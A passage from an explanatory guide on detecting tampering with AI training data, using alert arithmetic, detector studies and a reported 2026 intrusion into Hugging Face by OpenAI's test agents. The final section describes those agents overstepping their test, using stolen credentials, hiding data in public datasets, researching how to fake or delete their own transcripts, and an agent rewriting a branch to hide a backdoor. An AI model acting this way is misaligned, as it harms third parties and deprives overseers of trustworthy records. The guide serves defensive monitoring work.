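so the odds that an edit is sabotage are about one and a half times as high once we know that it came outside office hours. With the figure from IT and telecoms the factor is 1.2. In the banking study at most 30% of the incidents could have happened entirely outside working hours, which gives a factor of 0.75 or less. An edit at night would then be slightly reassuring. The comparison is crude, because it sets American insiders from around 2000 against open-source developers, many of them volunteers. A company with strict office hours would get a higher factor.

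Working hours vary between developers as well as between projects. Among the 1,108 most active developers, 66% kept to office hours, while the rest worked mostly from noon to midnight, including at weekends. Paid developers were more likely to keep office hours, but in the Firefox browser project, about one in ten of the paid developers the researchers identified belonged to the group that worked most outside those hours.

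Working hours also change over time. Log4j's busiest eight hours started at 17:15 in the first half of the project's history and at 09:45 in the second. Claes and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses working hours as a signal needs a baseline for each individual. They wanted to detect stress and overwork, but security teams need individual baselines too.

### One malicious edit among 1,200 alerts

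Suppose the phishing company's staff make 10,000 edits in a month, of which 2 are malicious. Most of the staff keep office hours, so only 12% of the harmless edits fall at night, compared with 60% of the malicious ones. These invented figures are kinder to the alert than the studies are, since they make the factor 5 instead of 1.45. The company flags every edit at night:

harmless alerts = 9,998 × 12% ≈ 1,200
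malicious alerts = 2 × 60% = 1.2
precision = 1.2 / (1,200 + 1.2) ≈ 0.1%

The security team would have to review about 1,200 alerts to find roughly one malicious edit. At five minutes per alert, the review would take 100 hours a month. On average, the alert would miss 0.8 of the 2 malicious edits.

The alert makes the search for malicious edits five times as productive. If the team reviewed 1,200 edits at random, it would expect to find 0.24 malicious ones, compared with 1.2 if it chose the edits by time. Even so, only about one in 1,000 flagged edits would be malicious.

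Individual baselines improve the result, but not by enough. Suppose they cut the share of harmless edits that trigger an alert from 12% to 2% and still catch 40% of the malicious ones. The team would then get about 200 alerts containing 0.8 malicious edits, a precision of 0.4%. For half the alerts to be real at the original detection rate, there could be only 1.2 false positives per 10,000 edits. A model of people's working hours is unlikely to achieve that, because people have too many ordinary reasons to work late. The time of an edit is more useful when combined with other signs, such as an account changing a dataset for the first time.

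### Night jobs, distant teams and busy weeks

Service accounts are often scheduled to run at night. If the collection program writes new messages between 2:00 and 2:40, a rule against night edits will flag it every day. The team will soon exclude the account from the rule, and an attacker who takes it over can then write at night without triggering an alert.

With its own baseline, the account is one of the easier ones to monitor. A program that starts at 2:00 every night keeps a much more regular schedule than Anna, so a write at 14:00 would deserve attention. The main false positives would come from reruns after a failure, which the scheduler's record should show. An attacker who controls the collection program can avoid this check by waiting until 2:00.

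Companies with staff around the world have the opposite problem, since somebody is always at work. If the company hires annotators in Manila, their 9:00 to 17:00 workday is 1:00 to 9:00 UTC, which is mostly night in Dublin. A rule based on Dublin's hours would flag most of the Manila team's work. It would also miss an intruder who used a Manila annotator's password at 15:00 in Dublin, when it is late evening in Manila. The company therefore needs to know each user's usual time zone and, ideally, their business trips.

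Individual baselines also fail when the whole team stays until midnight for a week to finish a dataset, because everyone departs from their usual pattern at once. The company can compare each person with colleagues on the same night as well as with their own past. If eight of the ten annotators are editing at 23:00, Anna's edits at 23:00 are normal for that night. Elastic supports such comparisons and gives the example of a workstation that is active at an unusual hour compared with other workstations.

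That would remove most of the false alarms, but a deadline is also a good time to tamper, because the team is tired and in a hurry and the data is about to go into a model.

### AI agents that work at all hours

A time-of-day alert can't pick out suspicious edits by an AI agent that works evenly through the day. Each hour contains 1/24 of the agent's edits, so every edit has the same surprisal, log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits.

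The agent can also spoil the baseline of the person whose login it uses. Suppose Anna starts an agent under her own account, and it corrects ten labels an hour around the clock. After 30 days it has added 7,200 edits to her 1,000, including 300 between 3:00 and 4:00. The probability of an edit in that hour rises from 0.1% to

(300 + 1) / (8,200 + 24) ≈ 3.7%

and the surprise falls from 10 bits to 4.8. An intruder with Anna's password could now edit labels at 3:00 without triggering an alert. The company can prevent this by leaving edits that the log attributes to the agent out of Anna's baseline.

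Agents also affect company-wide rules. If agents working evenly across all 24 hours made half of the harmless edits in the earlier example, a third of their edits would fall in an eight-hour night, and the share of all harmless edits made at night would rise from 12% to about 23%. The team would get almost twice as many alerts for the same 1.2 malicious edits, and precision would fall to about 0.05%.

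An agent's normal edits follow a task that somebody assigned, usually within minutes or hours. If the agent changes labels when its task queue is empty, or two days after its last task ended, a reviewer should find out why. The person who assigns the tasks has habits, so the company can apply the time-of-day model to the assignments rather than to the agent's edits. Neither check helps if the agent does something harmful during a genuine task.

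### The insider who acts at noon

An insider who knows about the alert can avoid it by tampering during office hours. Similarly, one bank insider whom Randazzo and colleagues interviewed knew that auditors were busiest at the end of each month, quarter and year, so he committed his crimes at other times.

Ben could delete the 300 bank messages at noon on a Tuesday, while hundreds of other edits are arriving. His surprise score would then be near its minimum. If every insider did this, an alert for night-time edits would flag only honest people and careless intruders.

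Ben could also schedule his deletions to run later, at any hour. In one case in the banking study, an employee planted a hidden program that deleted 10 billion files in March 2002, after he had quit. The log of the deletions would have shown when the program ran, not when he installed it. An investigator who checked only who was online when Ben's deletions ran would be looking for the wrong person. The record of who created the scheduled job would be more helpful.

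### Time relative to a freeze, a release or a resignation

Clock time ignores what is happening in the company. An edit at 3:00 in a quiet week may matter less than one at 11:00 on the morning when training starts. The company can therefore measure time from events that change an insider's opportunities or motives:

| Event | Edit to look for | Common harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data freeze | Any change between the freeze and the training run | A late correction that someone approved |
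| Release of a model | An unusual label change shortly before the final training run | Everyone is finishing their work |
| Resignation or dismissal | Large changes in the last days, or any activity after departure | Handing over or tidying up |

A data freeze is the point after which nobody may change the dataset for a given training run. It makes a good reference point because almost no edits should come after it. Suppose 20 of the month's 10,000 edits come after a freeze, including one of the two malicious edits. An alert on edits after the freeze would have a precision of 1 in 20, or 5%, which is 50 times that of the night-time alert. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why a rule that people normally obey produces better alerts than a habit they often break. The freeze also applies equally to Anna, the annotators in Manila and the agents.

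The same studies support watching departures. Keeney and colleagues found that a specific event or series of events triggered the attack in 92% of the sabotage cases. Job loss was the most common trigger, at 47%. A city employee who had missed a promotion deleted files the day before the successful candidate took office. Kowalski and colleagues describe a developer who stayed late and copied hundreds of confidential files from projects that weren't his two days before he resigned. The choice of files and the resignation made the pattern clearer than the unusual hour alone. His employer discovered the copying only after he had left, when someone noticed many deletions in his computer's log.

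That order of events is a serious limitation. The company usually learns of a resignation after the employee has decided to leave, so it has to search the previous weeks of the log. Nearly everyone who resigns is harmless. The search also needs information from the personnel department, which raises questions about staff privacy that a search by time of day largely avoids.

Monitoring is much simpler after an employee leaves, because the account should produce no events and any event should trigger an alert. In 26% of the sabotage cases, the insider could attack after leaving because the employer had never disabled his access. However, a third of the saboteurs used somebody else's username and password, so alerts on their own old accounts would not have detected them.

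An attacker outside the company can also time an edit, for instance by changing a web page just before a collection program copies it, and checks on staff hours and resignations won't detect him. An insider can similarly plan around a freeze. If Ben knows that the data freezes at 18:00 on Friday, he can delete the bank messages that afternoon, among everyone else's last corrections.

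## Alerts on who changes datasets and labels

If a network administrator who has never touched a label file changes 65 labels, the edit is unusual whatever the time of day. The security company Palo Alto Networks includes ready-made alerts for such events in its monitoring software, Cortex. Nobody seems to have published tests of these alerts, so the best evidence of how well they might work comes from experiments on other kinds of insider attack.

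### Two commercial alerts

Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI dataset modification* describes an alert for changes to a dataset by a cloud identity, which can be a person's account or a service account. The company's *Suspicious AI Dataset Label Modification* describes an alert for changes to dataset labels.

| | Dataset alert | Label alert |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A cloud identity modified an AI dataset | An identity that typically doesn't interact with labels changed them |
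| Training period | 30 days | 30 days |
| Activation period | 14 days | 14 days |
| Deduplication period | 5 days | 5 days |
| Required data | Audit log from AWS, Azure or Google Cloud | Audit log from AWS, Azure or Google Cloud |
| Severity | Low, or "informational" from an internal network address | Low |
| Suggested investigation | Examine the changed datasets, find the affected models and look for other unusual activity by the identity | Check the identity and whether the labels are correct |

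According to Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics detection time intervals*, the training period is how far back Cortex looks to build its constantly updated baseline. The activation period is the minimum span of log data it needs before it can raise an alert. If the phishing company turns on the label alert on 1 March and has no earlier logs to load, it can't expect an alert before 15 March. Someone who is already tampering with labels by then may look like a regular editor.

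A thirty-day baseline is also short for some jobs. If a data engineer corrects labels only once a quarter, the baseline would contain no earlier corrections, so each new one could trigger an alert.

Cortex suppresses further alerts for the same behaviour during the five-day deduplication period. Suppose Ben triggers an alert on Monday by correcting a few labels, and a reviewer closes it. If Ben tampers with labels on Wednesday, he may not trigger a new alert. A reviewer who closes an alert should check the account's log again at the end of the five days.

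Both alerts depend on the cloud provider's log, which may omit changes to individual files unless the customer has turned on logging for them. At the phishing company, the cloud log also records all the annotators' edits under the labelling tool's service account, which changes labels all day. The label alert could therefore catch someone who bypasses the tool and edits a label file directly, but not an annotator who tampers with labels through the tool. To cover annotators, the company would have to apply a similar rule to the tool's own log.

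Assigning lower severity to changes from internal addresses makes sense against intruders, who often connect from elsewhere. But it also gives the lowest priority to alerts about an insider who edits the dataset at his desk.

Neither page gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, so a customer can't calculate the precision to expect. A low severity rating doesn't show how many of the alerts are real. To prevent floods of alerts, Cortex automatically disables a detector that reaches 5,000 matches in 24 hours, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics alerts and Analytics BIOCs* (2024), so a company that moves its whole dataset to a new bucket should check afterwards that the detectors are still on.

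Vendors can measure the precision of their alerts if customers grade them. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports 80.1% precision, based on 1,088 alerts that customers in 208 organisations graded. Those were general security alerts, not alerts about dataset edits, and customers graded only some of the alerts they received. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the software missed. Still, a comparable figure for the label alert would help a customer decide how much staff time to give it.

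### The MITRE ATLAS labels

Each alert has codes from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research non-profit. The label alert has the code for data poisoning, AML.T0020, according to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*.

The dataset alert has two codes. AML.T0018.000 stands for planting a backdoor by poisoning a model. According to MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity*, AML.T0059 stands for damaging a dataset to make it less useful, reduce trust in it or make people waste resources correcting errors. If the former colleagues at ByteDance are right about the damaged text features, that case would fit AML.T0059 well, since the project's lead researcher spent weeks looking for the fault.

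The codes describe what an attacker might be trying to do, but they aren't evidence of an attack. An innocent correction by a new annotator gets the same code as a malicious change. The codes help an analyst who knows little about machine learning look up why a label change could matter. MITRE also mentions poisoned training data among the ways attackers keep a foothold after passwords change. If Ben plants a backdoor in the phishing filter and the company dismisses him, closing his account won't remove the backdoor.

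### First-time access

The simplest behavioural check compares each event with the account's past actions. For example, if the account carl.v belongs to a network administrator and has never written to the label folder, its first write there triggers an alert.

The same check also works for reading dataset files. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious AI Dataset Download* describes an alert triggered when an identity that doesn't usually interact with dataset files accesses one. An attacker may need to read messages to choose which ones to relabel, so this alert could come before the tampering.

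New employees, new projects and holiday cover all produce harmless first-time events. So does a labelling tool that hands out messages at random, because an annotator's next message is nearly always one she has never edited. The company should therefore record first access to a folder or a type of task rather than to a single message.

### Comparison with colleagues

A first-time event is less suspicious if the person's colleagues do the same thing every day. When a new annotator opens the label folder, the program can compare her with the other annotators. Cortex can profile peer groups and compare an account with its own past, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics Concepts*.

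Google has used a more elaborate version since 2018, described in *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024). It represents a person by the colleagues they work with, based on meetings, code reviews, managers and cost centres, and a document by the people who opened it before. Its developers train a neural network on real pairs of person and document and on random mismatches, such as Anna's document paired with Carl. The network learns to give mismatches a high anomaly score without any examples of real attacks.

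Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, such a network ranks events by a ratio called lift:

lift = P(action | person's role) / P(action)

An event is more suspicious when its lift is lower. If 40% of all edits at the phishing company are to label files, but the share is 80% for annotators and 0.2% for network administrators, the lift is 2 for annotators and 0.005 for network administrators. If an archive receives only 0.01% of all edits but the archivist makes 5% of her edits there, her lift is 500. Edits to the archive are rare across the company but normal for her, so they don't raise the score.

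To test the system, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work, including unpublished AI research and model weights. Investigators identified 980 events as part of these simulated attacks. With a limit of ten people audited per day, the system found three or four of the 15 attackers among more than 100,000 employees. That limit allows at most 140 audits over 14 days, so about 2% to 3% of audits would have been of an attacker. These figures assume that analysts recognise every attack they look at.

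That is a good result for so large a company, but the exercise only tested for snooping. Facade ignores whether a person read a file or changed it, so it can't distinguish Anna checking a label file from Anna deleting it. It doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers. It also can't detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, as a malicious annotator's would.

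Attackers can also poison the detector. The researchers copied the attack events into Facade's training data as if they were normal. With up to four copies, Facade still found some attack events when analysts audited one event in 100,000. With 256 copies, it did worse than random selection.

### Unusual volume

A volume check counts events and compares the total with the usual number. Suppose Anna replaces an average of 20 label files a day, with a standard deviation of 6. If the company sets its limit two standard deviations above the average, the limit is

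20 + 2 × 6 = 32 files

A day with 900 replacements would stand out immediately. But if someone with Anna's password replaces ten extra files a day, her daily total rises only to about 30, and most days trigger no alert, even though the intruder replaces 300 files in 30 days. Monthly totals would reveal this more easily than daily ones, because random ups and downs partly cancel out over a month.

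### Unusual sequences

Some attacks consist of steps that are each ordinary. An administrator gives an account write permission, the account changes some labels, and the administrator withdraws the permission. A program can estimate how often each kind of event follows another. Suppose a bulk label edit follows one permission change in 200, and a withdrawal of the permission follows one such edit in 100. The probability that both follow a given permission change is then

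1/200 × 1/100 = 1 in 20,000

This simple model considers only the previous event. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) instead uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which can consider a longer history. The researchers trained it only on normal behaviour, so it flags sequences that differ from it.

The program also has to look at activity over a long enough period. If someone copies files on Monday, compresses them on Tuesday and uploads them on Wednesday, a program that examines each day separately cannot detect the whole sequence. An insider who changes the labelling instructions one week and uses them to justify relabelling data the next would be equally hard to spot.

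### Experiments on simulated companies

Companies rarely release logs of real insider attacks, so many researchers use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which simulates a company's logs. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release 4.2 contains 32,770,222 activities by 1,000 employees. Experts added 7,316 abnormal activities by 70 of the employees, or about one in every 4,500 activities.

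High scores can mislead at such a base rate. *ADSAGE* (2020) discusses an earlier method that detected 86% of threats with a 20% false positive rate, which would mean 200,000 false alarms per million harmless samples.

Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, show that two common measures can give opposite impressions of the same detector. They divided users' activity into 24-hour windows, trained a neural network to reconstruct normal ones, and treated badly reconstructed windows as anomalies. For one type of short attack, the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a random attack window scores higher than a random normal one, was 0.98. This measure doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. The PR-AUC, which is roughly the average precision over different alert thresholds, was only 0.23, so most alerts would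 have been false.

Training the network only on users with short attacks raised the PR-AUC for this type to 0.81. But short attacks were easy to miss among other people's activity. Adding a small amount of data from normal users lowered the score for short attacks as a group from 0.75 to 0.57, while the score for long attacks barely changed. Relabeling 40 messages in one afternoon would be closer to a short attack.

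Even these scores are probably optimistic. Beadles and Cain chose the weights for the two parts of the anomaly score by trying combinations on the test data. They also built their tests mainly from the 99 malicious users' records and left out most of the 2,000 normal users, who would generate most of the false positives in a real company.

A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss malicious activity. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tested a method that turned each user's day into a short text and looked for unusual texts. It raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but detected practically no malicious days. The study wrongly describes the CERT dataset as data from a real enterprise.

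In *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), five security experts rated the realism of log entries from 1 to 5. The simulated CERT dataset averaged 1.78, while a dataset recorded from real students in a competition averaged 4.25. The researchers' own dataset, in which language models played the employees of 20-person organisations, averaged 4.20.

Yu and colleagues then tested four detectors. The F1 scores on CERT were between 0.91 and 0.96 in the detailed results, though the abstract gives an average of 0.99. On the new dataset, the scores were between 0.69 and 0.82, even though about a fifth of its log entries came from attacks, far more than in any normal company. Detectors trained on CERT typically flagged every harmless case in the new data. A company should therefore test a detector on its own logs before relying on it, even if the detector did very well on CERT.

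Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, gave ten language models 2,904 simulated records, 106 of them from insider threats. Among models with equally accurate final verdicts, some raised about 100 times as many false alarms as others at the first stage. In one scenario, an attacker tricks an employee by phone and logs in to her account, so the log shows her name. The better models cleared the employee, while others detected the attack but blamed her.

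None of these datasets covers tampering with training data. CERT records logons, connected devices, files, e-mails and web visits, but not label changes or dataset versions. The lessons about base rates and misleading scores should carry over, because they follow from the arithmetic, but the scores don't carry over and can't be used to estimate how often an alert on label edits would be right.

### Suspicious code commits

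Dataset edits are more like code changes than like e-mails or web visits. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that looks for malicious commits without reading the code. It checks whether the author has changed the files before, whether the change is unusually large, whether it affects sensitive files, and how trustworthy the author seems from their record in the project. The tool flags any commit that breaks enough of its rules and lists the reasons.

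The researchers tested the tool on 15 projects that each contained a known malicious commit. It found 8 of the 15 and flagged 114 commits in total:

precision = 8 / 114 ≈ 7%

The 15 projects had 2,347 commits, so flagging commits at random would have given a precision of about 0.6%, and the tool's precision was about 11 times that. However, Gonzalez and colleagues adjusted its settings on the same 15 projects, 13 of which had been infected by the same malware, so new attacks would probably be harder to find. All seven missed commits came from contributors the tool rated as trustworthy, which suggests it may miss insiders.

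First-time changes to a file caused many of the tool's false positives. The tool flagged 34 of 8,978 commits in the web framework Angular.js, none of which were known to be malicious. Of the flagged commits, 85% changed files that the author had never modified before, and most were routine maintenance of development tools.

The idea of sensitive files applies well to training data. The phishing company could watch the list of files the training job loads, the junk-score threshold and the messages it uses to test the filter especially closely. Other parts apply less well. A commit usually has a message explaining it, and sometimes a discussion among reviewers, whereas a label edit may only replace one word with another. Most projects also have at most a few thousand commits in their history, while annotators can change that many labels in a week.

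### Combining two signals

In the earlier example, the phishing company's staff made 10,000 edits in a month, 2 of them malicious. An alert on edits at night flagged 60% of the malicious edits and 12% of the harmless ones. As a second signal, the company now checks whether the editor has changed this dataset before. Suppose 50% of malicious edits and 1% of harmless ones come from someone who hasn't.

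If the two signals are independent, the company can multiply the percentages:

harmless alerts = 9,998 × 12% × 1% ≈ 12
malicious alerts = 2 × 60% × 50% = 0.6
precision = 0.6 / (12 + 0.6) ≈ 5%

| Alert | Harmless edits flagged | Malicious edits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At night | 1,200 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| First-time editor | 100 | 1.0 | 1% |
| Both | 12 | 0.6 | 5% |

A reviewer can check the 12 or 13 edits flagged by the combined alert in about an hour, compared with 100 hours for the night-time alerts, but the combined alert misses 1.4 of the 2 malicious edits on average.

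Independence means that, among harmless edits, first-time editors work at night no more often than everyone else, and that the same holds among malicious edits. This often isn't true. Suppose the company hires a team in Manila, whose working day is mostly night in Dublin. Of the 100 harmless edits by first-time editors, perhaps 60 now fall at night instead of 12:

precision = 0.6 / (60 + 0.6) ≈ 1%

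This is no better than the first-time alert alone, because the two signals now have largely the same cause, a new team abroad.

The two signals may not be independent among malicious edits either. An intruder with a stolen password may well work at night and be new to the dataset, whereas Ben knows the data and works normal hours, so his edits have neither signal. With the same percentages as before, anywhere from 10% to 50% of malicious edits could have both signals. If the harmless alerts stay at 12, precision is between 1.6% and 7.7%. The company can use its own log to count the harmless edits with both signals, but it will rarely have enough known attacks to do the same for malicious edits.

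Flynt found that a rule requiring two signals could never catch a careless insider whose mistake appeared in only one kind of record. A malicious annotator who uses the labelling tool as usual might also leave only one clue, such as a run of changes that favour one bank.

The company could loosen the signals to catch more attackers. Suppose it counts everyone with fewer than 50 past edits as new, which covers all malicious edits but also 20% of harmless ones. Combined with the night-time signal, this flags 1.2 malicious edits and 240 harmless ones, and precision drops to 0.5%.

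*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for honeypots, decoys that staff normally have no reason to open. In its mathematical model, a rule that requires more evidence before accusing an insider needs more decoys to detect the same share of attackers. The extra decoys also give harmless people more chances to stumble on them, which can outweigh the benefit of the stricter rule. In one configuration with ten decoys, the rule that required three stages of evidence had a more than 99.99% chance of falsely flagging a harmless insider.

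### Paid annotators

An alert on label changes by people who don't normally make them won't catch an annotator who tampers with labels, because changing labels is an annotator's job. MITRE's *Data* warns that an adversary can poison a private dataset by altering the labels that an outside labelling service produces. If the service's staff share one login, the company can't tell which annotator made a change, so it should require a separate account for each annotator.

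The company then has to check the labels themselves. One way is to mix in messages whose correct label it already knows. Suppose 2% of an annotator's messages are such test messages, and he wrongly marks 40 phishing messages that imitate one bank as legitimate. If he can't recognise the test messages, the probability that the 40 include at least one is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

This works only if the test messages include imitations of that bank. Otherwise, an annotator who labels ordinary messages correctly would pass.

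Another way is to have a second annotator label some messages without seeing the first answer. If the company does this for 10% of messages, the probability that it covers at least one of the 40 rises to

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 99%

Using a second annotator adds 10% more labelling. The second annotator shouldn't be a friend of the first, because the two could agree on the wrong answer.

One disagreement proves little, because honest annotators also disagree. It would be more suspicious if an annotator who rarely disagrees with others labeled four messages about the same bank "legitimate" when others labeled them "phishing". But he may have misread the instructions for that bank, so a third person should label the messages, and the company should check whether other annotators with the same instructions made the same mistake.

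### From alert to decision

Suppose the account carl.v changes 65 labels directly in the cloud store at 23:10 on 10 March, and the label alert fires. The next version of the dataset, version 66, will contain the change.

The company should first freeze version 66 so that no training job can use it, and save copies of the old and new label files and the relevant logs. The nightly job can train on version 65 in the meantime, so a false alarm would do little harm. If someone else might be using Carl's password, the company should also suspend his account's write permission.

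Next, a reviewer compares the new labels with the last trusted version. The previous version is suitable only if the reviewer has reason to believe it is clean. If someone has been changing ten labels a day for a month, comparing with yesterday's version shows only ten of about 300 changes. A better choice is the last version someone reviewed, or one from before the account's first edit.

If the comparison shows that 61 of the 65 changes turned "phishing" into "legitimate", and that 58 of those messages imitate the same bank, the changes would be hard to explain as random error. But if the new file has the same hash as the one in version 40, Carl may have restored an old backup by mistake. The reviewer can compare the hashes in a few seconds.

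Someone should ask Carl only after that, preferably in person or by phone, because an intruder could answer messages sent to his account. It is better to ask what he worked on that evening than to show him the evidence straight away. At a precision of 5%, 19 out of 20 alerts are false, so the question shouldn't sound like an accusation and few people need to know about it. But a guilty insider could use the warning to destroy evidence, so the company should save the logs before it talks to Carl.

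If the labels are wrong, the reviewer should restore only those 65 labels and publish the result as version 67, because going back to version 65 would also undo everyone else's work since then. Version 66 stays in the archive as evidence. The job records show whether any model was trained on it and needs retraining. If the change was legitimate because Carl has moved to the labelling team, the reviewer notes this in the alert so that the next analyst doesn't have to repeat the investigation.

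## Checking for altered data after the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the public site where developers share models and datasets. Many developers train on data from the site, so Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had changed as well as what they had read. It found no sign that they had tampered with public datasets. The strength of that evidence depends on which records the company checked, because a search can miss tampering.

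### From the attack to the August reports

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First recovered action, at 02:28 UTC, on systems outside Hugging Face |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access; last recovered action at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
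| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its full technical report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its own report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

OpenAI (2026) said the models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models exploit software flaws. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its account of the attack's length. The campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. An investigator looking for altered datasets would therefore start with the logs from 11 to 13 July.

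### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a combination of several alerts exposed the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the July report, several security tools had raised signals during the attack, but the system hadn't given them enough priority. Nobody connected them in time to stop the agents early.

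About two-thirds of the recovered actions took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, and the weekend timing probably hindered the response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### The records behind the 17,600 actions

Much of the evidence came from the agents' own logs. The agents ran commands from a machine outside Hugging Face, and the company retrieved some of that machine's logs while stopping the attack. According to the technical report's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the investigators compared these logs with Hugging Face's own. The company's logs came from the machines that process datasets and from its API, the interface that other programs use. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

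That figure counts only what the logs preserved. The agents may have done more and deleted the entries.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI testing organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that agents researched how to fake, edit or delete transcripts of their own work. They explain that the agents wrongly expected the test's scorer to check how they had solved each task. OpenAI states in its August report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. These findings concern transcripts at OpenAI, not the logs Hugging Face retrieved, but they are a good reason to compare an agent's log with one it couldn't edit.

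According to OpenAI, the agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. They could have altered any log stored only on that machine.

### Reading the logs with AI

Hugging Face gave the log of 17,600 actions to analysis agents built on language models. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than days. At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work, to read the log.

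Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but they refused because it contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company. A company that plans to analyse its logs with AI should test beforehand whether its model will process logs that contain attack commands.

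The agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic. Searching the encoded log for a dataset's name might therefore have found nothing even if the agents had altered that dataset.

A language model can also overlook an entry. The phishing-detection company could estimate how often this happens by adding 50 invented records of tampering to a copy of its log and counting how many the model finds. If the model really missed 6% of such records, it would find all 50 with a probability of only

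0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%

A perfect score would be fairly good evidence that the model misses fewer than 6% of real records, as long as the invented ones are as hard to find.

### What Hugging Face checked

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". (Spaces are applications that users run on the site.) It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had verified its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software). According to noze, their hashes matched the expected values.

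The July report added that the agents had accessed five datasets that appeared to contain test problems and solutions for ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. It also found that the agents had read an internal database belonging to the dataset server, which processes hosted datasets and answers searches of them. Dubach reports that Hugging Face saw no database writes from the nodes (machines in a cluster) it examined. Noze makes the broader claim that the agents never wrote to the database.

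That limit matters because agents could have written to a database from another machine. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 dataset-server workers and also obtained credentials for production databases. It doesn't say whether the dataset server's database was one of them. If it was, an agent could have used the credentials from a machine that Hugging Face hadn't examined. A complete log kept by the database would cover writes from any machine.

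When Hugging Face says it found no tampering with public datasets, it presumably means material that other people had published and relied on, because the agents did write to public datasets. They published some of their own and used them to store commands and stolen files. OpenAI also describes an agent that "repurposed" a public dataset to hold a private file, but doesn't say who owned the dataset.

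Edits made through real users' accounts are harder to detect. On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and confirmed that they gave write access. If an agent had used one to edit the credential owner's dataset, the history would show the owner's name, so it would be safer to ask all 14 owners to confirm their recent changes.

An investigation can also miss changes made before the period it covers. OpenAI reports that on 26 May, in an unrelated test, its agents used exposed credentials to write a file to a Hugging Face repository. It has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. But comparing a dataset with a copy from 8 July, the day before the campaign began, wouldn't reveal a change made in May.

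The review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes in source code, according to noze. But OpenAI later reported that agents had modified a private code repository on 13 July and proposed a change. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted before the change reached any product. Both accounts could be right if the review covered only what remained after the deletion. This incident involved code rather than training data, but deleting a branch in a dataset's repository could hide a change in the same way.

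### No evidence of change and evidence of no change

"We found no evidence of tampering" describes the result of a search. How reassuring it is depends on how likely the search was to find tampering if there had been any. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder altered a particular dataset, and that searching the logs would reveal an alteration 60% of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance that the dataset was altered is still

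(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

Now suppose she compares every file with a hash saved before the intrusion, a check that would miss an alteration once in 1,000 cases:

(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9) ≈ 0.01%

The percentages are invented, but they show why a hash comparison can support the claim that nobody changed the data, while an incomplete log search supports only the weaker claim.

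| Record | What it can establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes saved before the intrusion | The file is the same now as it was then | The intruder replaced the saved hashes too |
| Commit history | Which account changed which file, and when | Somebody rewrote the history |
| Independent copy | Whether the file changed, and exactly how | The copy updated itself from the altered original |
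| Complete log of writes | Nobody wrote to the file during the intrusion | The log has gaps, or the intruder could edit it |

A commit history works like a hash chain, but anyone with sufficient rights can replace a whole branch. An AI agent did this to hide malicious code during a British government test, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A dataset's owner can detect such a replacement by keeping the latest commit's identifier outside the repository.

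Independent copies can exist without anyone planning them. During the attack, a threat-monitoring team outside Hugging Face automatically catalogued two public repositories that the agents were using for storage. It listed 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, along with the commit histories, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. Investigators can compare this collection with Hugging Face's account, although its upload times cover less than nine hours of the campaign. The collection doesn't show whether the agents altered anyone else's dataset. The best independent copies for checking that are the ones users downloaded before the attack.

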